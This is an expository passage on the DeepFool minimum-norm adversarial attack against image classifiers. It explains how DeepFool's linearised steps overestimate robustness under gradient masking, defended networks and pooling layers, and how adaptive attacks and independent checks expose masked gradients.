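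DeepFool sets its step length by dividing the logit gap by the rate at which the gap closes at the current point. The true distance is the gap divided by the average rate along the shortest path to the boundary. If the gap closes slowly near the input and faster farther away, the first step is too long.

In the toy classifier of dark and light two-pixel images, the gap at the black image is 5 and closes by 5 per unit of distance, so the boundary is at distance 1. Suppose the classifier is flattened near the image, so that the gap closes by only 0.5 per unit over the first 0.9 and then drops steeply to zero at 1. The boundary hasn't moved, but DeepFool's first step now has length 5/0.5 = 10. The label is different at that point, so the search stops and returns 10.

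A noisy gradient can also send the step in the wrong direction. The original gap is 5 − 3a − 4b, where a and b are the brightnesses of the two pixels. Adding a fine ripple, 0.05 sin(200a), changes the gap by at most 0.05 and the distance to the boundary by at most 0.01. But at the black image, the ripple changes the gradient from (−3, −4) to (7, −4). DeepFool's step is then (−0.54, 0.31), which increases the gap to about 5.35 and moves the image farther from the boundary.

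Uniformly small gradients do no harm, since rescaling all the logits leaves DeepFool's steps unchanged.

Gradient masking occurs when a model's gradients are of little use in finding adversarial examples, even though such examples exist. *Measuring the False Sense of Security* (2022) treats it as a matter of degree. Masking became notorious because it made some defences seem to work. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), Athalye, Carlini and Wagner examined nine defences from one machine learning conference, all of which had been presented as robust against attackers with full access to the model. Seven relied on masked gradients, and new attacks defeated six of those completely and one partially.

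Ordinary training can mask gradients too. In *Busting the Paper Ballot*, Mahmood, Verma and colleagues (2025) trained undefended classifiers to tell marked bubbles on US ballot papers from blank ones. For one image, a ResNet-20 produced logits of 49.2 and −48.6, so the probability of the second class was about 3 × 10⁻⁴³, which 32-bit arithmetic rounded to zero. The gradient of the training loss then became exactly zero, so a standard attack had no direction to follow. The network appeared to keep 64.7% accuracy under APGD, a fixed-budget attack, when the attack used this loss and could change every pixel by 32/255. Accuracy fell to zero when the attack used the difference between the two logits instead.

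DeepFool avoids this problem when it runs on logits, because it uses the difference between them. But it has no protection against misleading gradients from earlier layers.

### Defended networks

Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues tested DeepFool on defended networks as well as ordinary ones. The table compares its median ℓ2 length with the smallest median that any of the seven attacks in each test achieved:

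| Network | Training | DeepFool | Smallest median | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | Ordinary | 0.31 | 0.09 | 3.4 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | Adversarial | 1.36 | 0.80 | 1.7 |
| MNIST network | Interval bound propagation | 5.31 | 1.26 | 4.2 |

Interval bound propagation calculates limits on the logits when every pixel can vary within a given range, and trains the network to keep the right label throughout that range. On a network trained this way, DeepFool changed the label of only 93.4% of the digits, and its median perturbation length was 5.31, equivalent to changing all 784 pixels by 0.19. ALMA changed the label of every digit, with a median length of 1.26.

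On an undefended MNIST network in the same paper, ALMA's median was 1.34. By that measure, the defence did not improve ℓ2 robustness, which is possible because it targets ℓ∞ perturbations. DeepFool's 5.31 would suggest that the defended network is several times as robust as an ordinary one.

Other attacks also had trouble with the defended MNIST network. FAB's median was 3.34, and Carlini–Wagner fooled the network on less than 5% of the digits. ALMA itself needed 1,000 steps, and its median was four times as large with 100. But SuperDeepFool reached 1.37 with 52 gradients per image, only nine more than DeepFool. Gradients near the boundary were useful, but DeepFool stops as soon as it gets there.

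On ImageNet, adversarial training halved the ratio, probably because it makes the network smoother. In an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, the norm of the Hessian is on average 74 times the norm of the gradient, compared with 4.3 times in a network trained on DDN's adversarial examples. The adversarially trained network's boundary is farther away, so the linearisation has to hold over a longer distance. Multiplying each figure by the median distance (0.09 and 0.73) to account for this still gives a lower value for the adversarially trained network, about 3 compared with 7. DeepFool should therefore be more accurate on that network, and the measured perturbations agree. Without a line search, its typical perturbation was 1.4 times as long as SuperDeepFool's, compared with 2.1 times on the ordinary network.

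A smaller error can still change which of two networks ranks as more robust. Two other adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks in the paper had DeepFool distances of 1.73 and 1.36, so the first looked 27% more robust. Their SuperDeepFool distances were 0.91 and 1.04, which reversed the order, and ALMA, DDN, FAB and FMN also gave the second network the larger distance. Adding a line search to DeepFool shortened its distances to 1.40 and 1.13 but did not correct the order.

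These ratios are limited evidence about gradient masking. A large ratio proves that DeepFool missed shorter perturbations, but the attacks that found them also use gradients, so the gradients were not useless. A small ratio does not rule out masking, because if masking made every attack in the comparison return perturbations that were too long, the ratio could still be close to 1.

The AttackBench results of Cinà and colleagues show how much DeepFool's performance depends on the defence. These are the ℓ2 optimality scores on its five CIFAR-10 networks, where 100% means matching the best known perturbations:

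| Training or defence | DeepFool | Fast gradient sign | FAB | DDN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 67.2% | 45.5% | 96.8% | 98.0% |
| Certified defence | 58.0% | 45.6% | 84.1% | 88.7% |
| Adversarial training, extra data | 50.0% | 35.9% | 93.6% | 96.6% |
| Confidence-calibrated adversarial training | 27.1% | 25.6% | 96.8% | 97.9% |
| k-winners-take-all | 1.2% | 38.6% | 1.4% | 83.2% |

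DeepFool's lower score with adversarial training is consistent with the smaller ratios above, because the optimality score also depends on how widely a network's distances vary.

Confidence-calibrated training trains a network to make less confident predictions on adversarial examples. On networks trained this way, DeepFool did little better than a single gradient step, while DDN and FAB came close to the best known distances. Those two attacks worked using the networks' gradients, so DeepFool's poor result came from its own algorithm.

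The k-winners-take-all defence keeps only the largest activations in a layer and sets the rest to zero. A tiny change to the image can change which activations are kept and make the logits jump, and the gradient doesn't reflect these jumps. DeepFool scored close to zero against this defence, even in the Foolbox version, which changed the label of every image. Most of that version's perturbations were at least about as large as the one needed for the hardest image, so it almost completely failed to find small perturbations despite its 100% success rate. The original program finished in about as few steps as on the undefended network, which suggests that some steps were far too long, as in the flattened toy classifier.

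FAB, which also projects onto a linearised boundary, failed in the same way. The best attack on this network, a version of APGD, scored 95.8%. Cinà and colleagues observe that nearly all the top-ranked attacks in their benchmark normalise the gradient or apply a linear projection to it, so the size of the raw gradient does not determine the step length as it does in DeepFool.

It can also be unclear from a larger DeepFool distance alone whether a model has become more robust. *DeepDefense* (2025) describes a defence that aligns a network's gradients with its features, and argues that DeepFool then searches along the direction of the image itself, in which most models are very robust. The gain in robustness is real if that direction remains the steepest all the way to the boundary, because no other direction is then better for an attacker. If it is the steepest only near the image, the boundary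 may be much closer in a direction that DeepFool never tries.

### Pooling layers in undefended networks

An ordinary change of architecture can have a similar effect. A pooling layer replaces each small patch of values with a single number, which is the largest value in max-pooling and the square root of the sum of squares in ℓ2-pooling. Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 and a MobileNet, a network designed for phones, with and without such layers. They continued each time until the training loss reached zero, and used no defence. These are the median ℓ2 lengths:

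| Attack | ResNet-18, no pooling | ResNet-18, max-pooling | MobileNet, no pooling | MobileNet, max-pooling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepFool | 0.40 | 0.90 | 0.51 | 0.95 |
| SuperDeepFool | 0.16 | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.23 |
| ALMA | 0.19 | 0.23 | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| DDN | 0.16 | 0.25 | 0.22 | 0.27 |
| FMN | 0.18 | 0.27 | 0.24 | 0.30 |
| Carlini–Wagner | 0.18 | 0.25 | 0.22 | 0.26 |

By DeepFool's measure, max-pooling makes the ResNet-18 2.25 times as robust. By SuperDeepFool's it adds 31%, and by ALMA's 21%. (The paper's text gives the effect as up to 50% for DeepFool and 4% for SuperDeepFool and ALMA, but these seem to be differences in length multiplied by a hundred.)

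DeepFool gave the correct direction of the change. Every attack, including AutoAttack, one of whose four attacks uses no gradients, found longer distances with max-pooling. When each pixel could change by 2/255, the ResNet-18 kept 17.2% accuracy with max-pooling and 1.1% without. At the more usual budget of 8/255, fixed-budget attacks reduced the accuracy of both versions to zero, so their results showed no difference between the two.

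The rest of DeepFool's increase is measurement error. Its median was 2.5 times SuperDeepFool's without pooling and 4.3 times with max-pooling, so the overestimate grew by a factor of 1.7. The cause is unclear. One possible cause is that max-pooling passes the gradient through only one value in each patch, so a step computed from that value may fail once another becomes the largest. However, DeepFool's median was just as high, at 0.91, with ℓ2-pooling, which spreads the gradient over the whole patch. Average curvature doesn't explain the error either, because the network with max-pooling had the lower curvature (14.9 against 22.8, measured as the Hessian norm divided by the gradient norm), which should have made linearisation more accurate.

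An error of a factor of 1.7 is large when comparing undefended architectures. DeepFool's median is 76% higher for the ResNet-18 with max-pooling than for the MobileNet without pooling, but SuperDeepFool's is only 5% higher. In the original DeepFool paper, CaffeNet scored 42% higher than GoogLeNet on ImageNet. An error of this size could produce that gap even if the true distances were equal, though nobody has shown that it did. A DeepFool ranking of two architectures is therefore weak evidence when the scores differ by less than a factor of two.

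DeepFool's error is sometimes similar across architectures. On CIFAR-10, its median perturbation sizes for the WRN-28-10 and the vision transformer differ by 12%, and SuperDeepFool's differ by 11%. DeepFool overestimated the smallest perturbation by about the same factor for both networks, so the comparison between them was still valid. Checking this requires a second, more accurate attack.

### Training and scoring with the same attack

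The same doubt applies to the robustness gains of about 50% on MNIST and 40% for Network in Network that Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues obtained by fine-tuning on DeepFool's perturbed images. They also measured these gains with DeepFool, so the fine-tuning may have made DeepFool overestimate the distance to the decision boundary instead of increasing that distance.

On a similar MNIST network, Brau and colleagues found that DeepFool's distances were 30% too long. If the true distances stayed the same while the score rose by half, that effect would have had to increase the excess from 30% to 95%. That seems a lot for five epochs of fine-tuning, but the pooling layers produced a larger shift without any training against DeepFool.

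The test errors are better evidence that training on DeepFool's images helped, although a lower test error is weak evidence of a greater distance to the boundary. Network in Network's error fell from 11.5% to 11.2% after training on DeepFool's images, but rose to 21.2% after training on images from the fast gradient sign method. Five more epochs on clean images left the errors of all four networks unchanged, so the extra training time did not cause these changes.

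The networks trained on doubled or tripled perturbations were less robust by DeepFool's score. A fall in this score is more convincing than a rise, because DeepFool has found shorter perturbations that do change the label. The fall could still exaggerate the loss of robustness if DeepFool estimates the smallest perturbation more accurately on the new network.

A later experiment shows how to avoid the problem. Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues fine-tuned a WRN-28-10 on SuperDeepFool's perturbations and compared it with a network given the same kind of training on DDN's. They attacked both networks with five minimum-norm attacks. SuperDeepFool's median perturbation size was 1.01 for the first network and 0.73 for the second, and the first network had a similar advantage under ALMA, DDN and FAB. It had none under FMN, whose median was 1.43 for both networks, but FMN's perturbations were the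 longest.

Tests with AutoAttack confirmed the improvement, but it was much smaller at the larger budget. At an ℓ2 budget of 0.3, the network trained with SuperDeepFool kept 83.1% accuracy, compared with 78.1% for the other network. At 0.5, the figures were 68.1% and 67.5%. The DeepFool paper includes no comparable test of its fine-tuned networks with independent attacks.

### Adapting the attack to the model

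Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues acknowledge that all gradient-based attacks, including DeepFool and their own, are prone to masking, and they name adapting the attack as the remedy. Athalye and colleagues define an adaptive attack as one built after the defence is complete, using everything known about it.

One of their examples is thermometer encoding, a defence that turns each brightness into a row of ones and zeros. A brightness of 0.66 becomes six ones and four zeros. The encoding changes in jumps, so its derivative is zero almost everywhere. Athalye and colleagues kept the real encoding when they computed the network's output, but replaced it with a smooth approximation when they computed the gradient. The defenders' attack had left the network with 50% accuracy when each pixel could change by up to 0.031. The adapted attack reduced accuracy to 1% with half that limit.

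When a defence uses randomness, an attacker can average the gradient over many random draws. One such defence randomly resizes and pads each image before classifying it. Its inventors reported 32.8% accuracy under their strongest attack, but accuracy fell to zero under an attack that averaged over the transformations.

Such changes are easy to make in an attack like PGD, which follows the gradient of a loss. One can replace the loss, or the way of computing its gradient, without changing the rest of the program. On the ballot images, Mahmood and colleagues needed only a different loss. *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks* (2025) instead divides the logits by the gap between them, which reduces rounding errors in the gradient of the usual loss. The user sets the step length separately, so the gradient only has to point in roughly the right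 direction.

DeepFool uses the same linearisation to set the target class and the direction and length of each step, so a substitute gradient needs the right size as well as the right direction. If it has the right direction but half the correct length, DeepFool's step doubles, while PGD's normalised step stays the same. With a random defence, DeepFool also needs a new stopping rule, because the label may change by chance on a single draw. Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues say that no single recipe works for adapting geometric attacks, and that researchers have put much more effort into loss-based ones.

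To judge when an attack needs adapting, a user can look for the warning signs listed by Athalye and colleagues, some of which apply directly to DeepFool. DeepFool does not limit the size of the perturbation, so it should eventually change every label, and its 93.4% on the defended MNIST network was already a reason for suspicion. A one-step attack should not beat an iterative one, but the fast gradient sign method beat DeepFool on the k-winners-take-all network. Random search should not find adversarial examples where a gradient attack finds none.

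Another check is to replace the gradient with random noise. *Keep It Real* (2025) did this to test a defence that compresses images before classifying them. The attack performed about as well with noise as with the real gradient, which suggests that the defence's apparent robustness came from gradient masking.

*Dummy-Aware Weighted Attack (DAWA)* (2026) reports that even AutoAttack, the standard collection of attacks, severely overestimates the robustness of defences that add dummy classes to a network, and proposes an attack adapted to them. *Auto-ART* (2026), a review of robustness testing, finds no unified procedure that handles masking in every kind of system.
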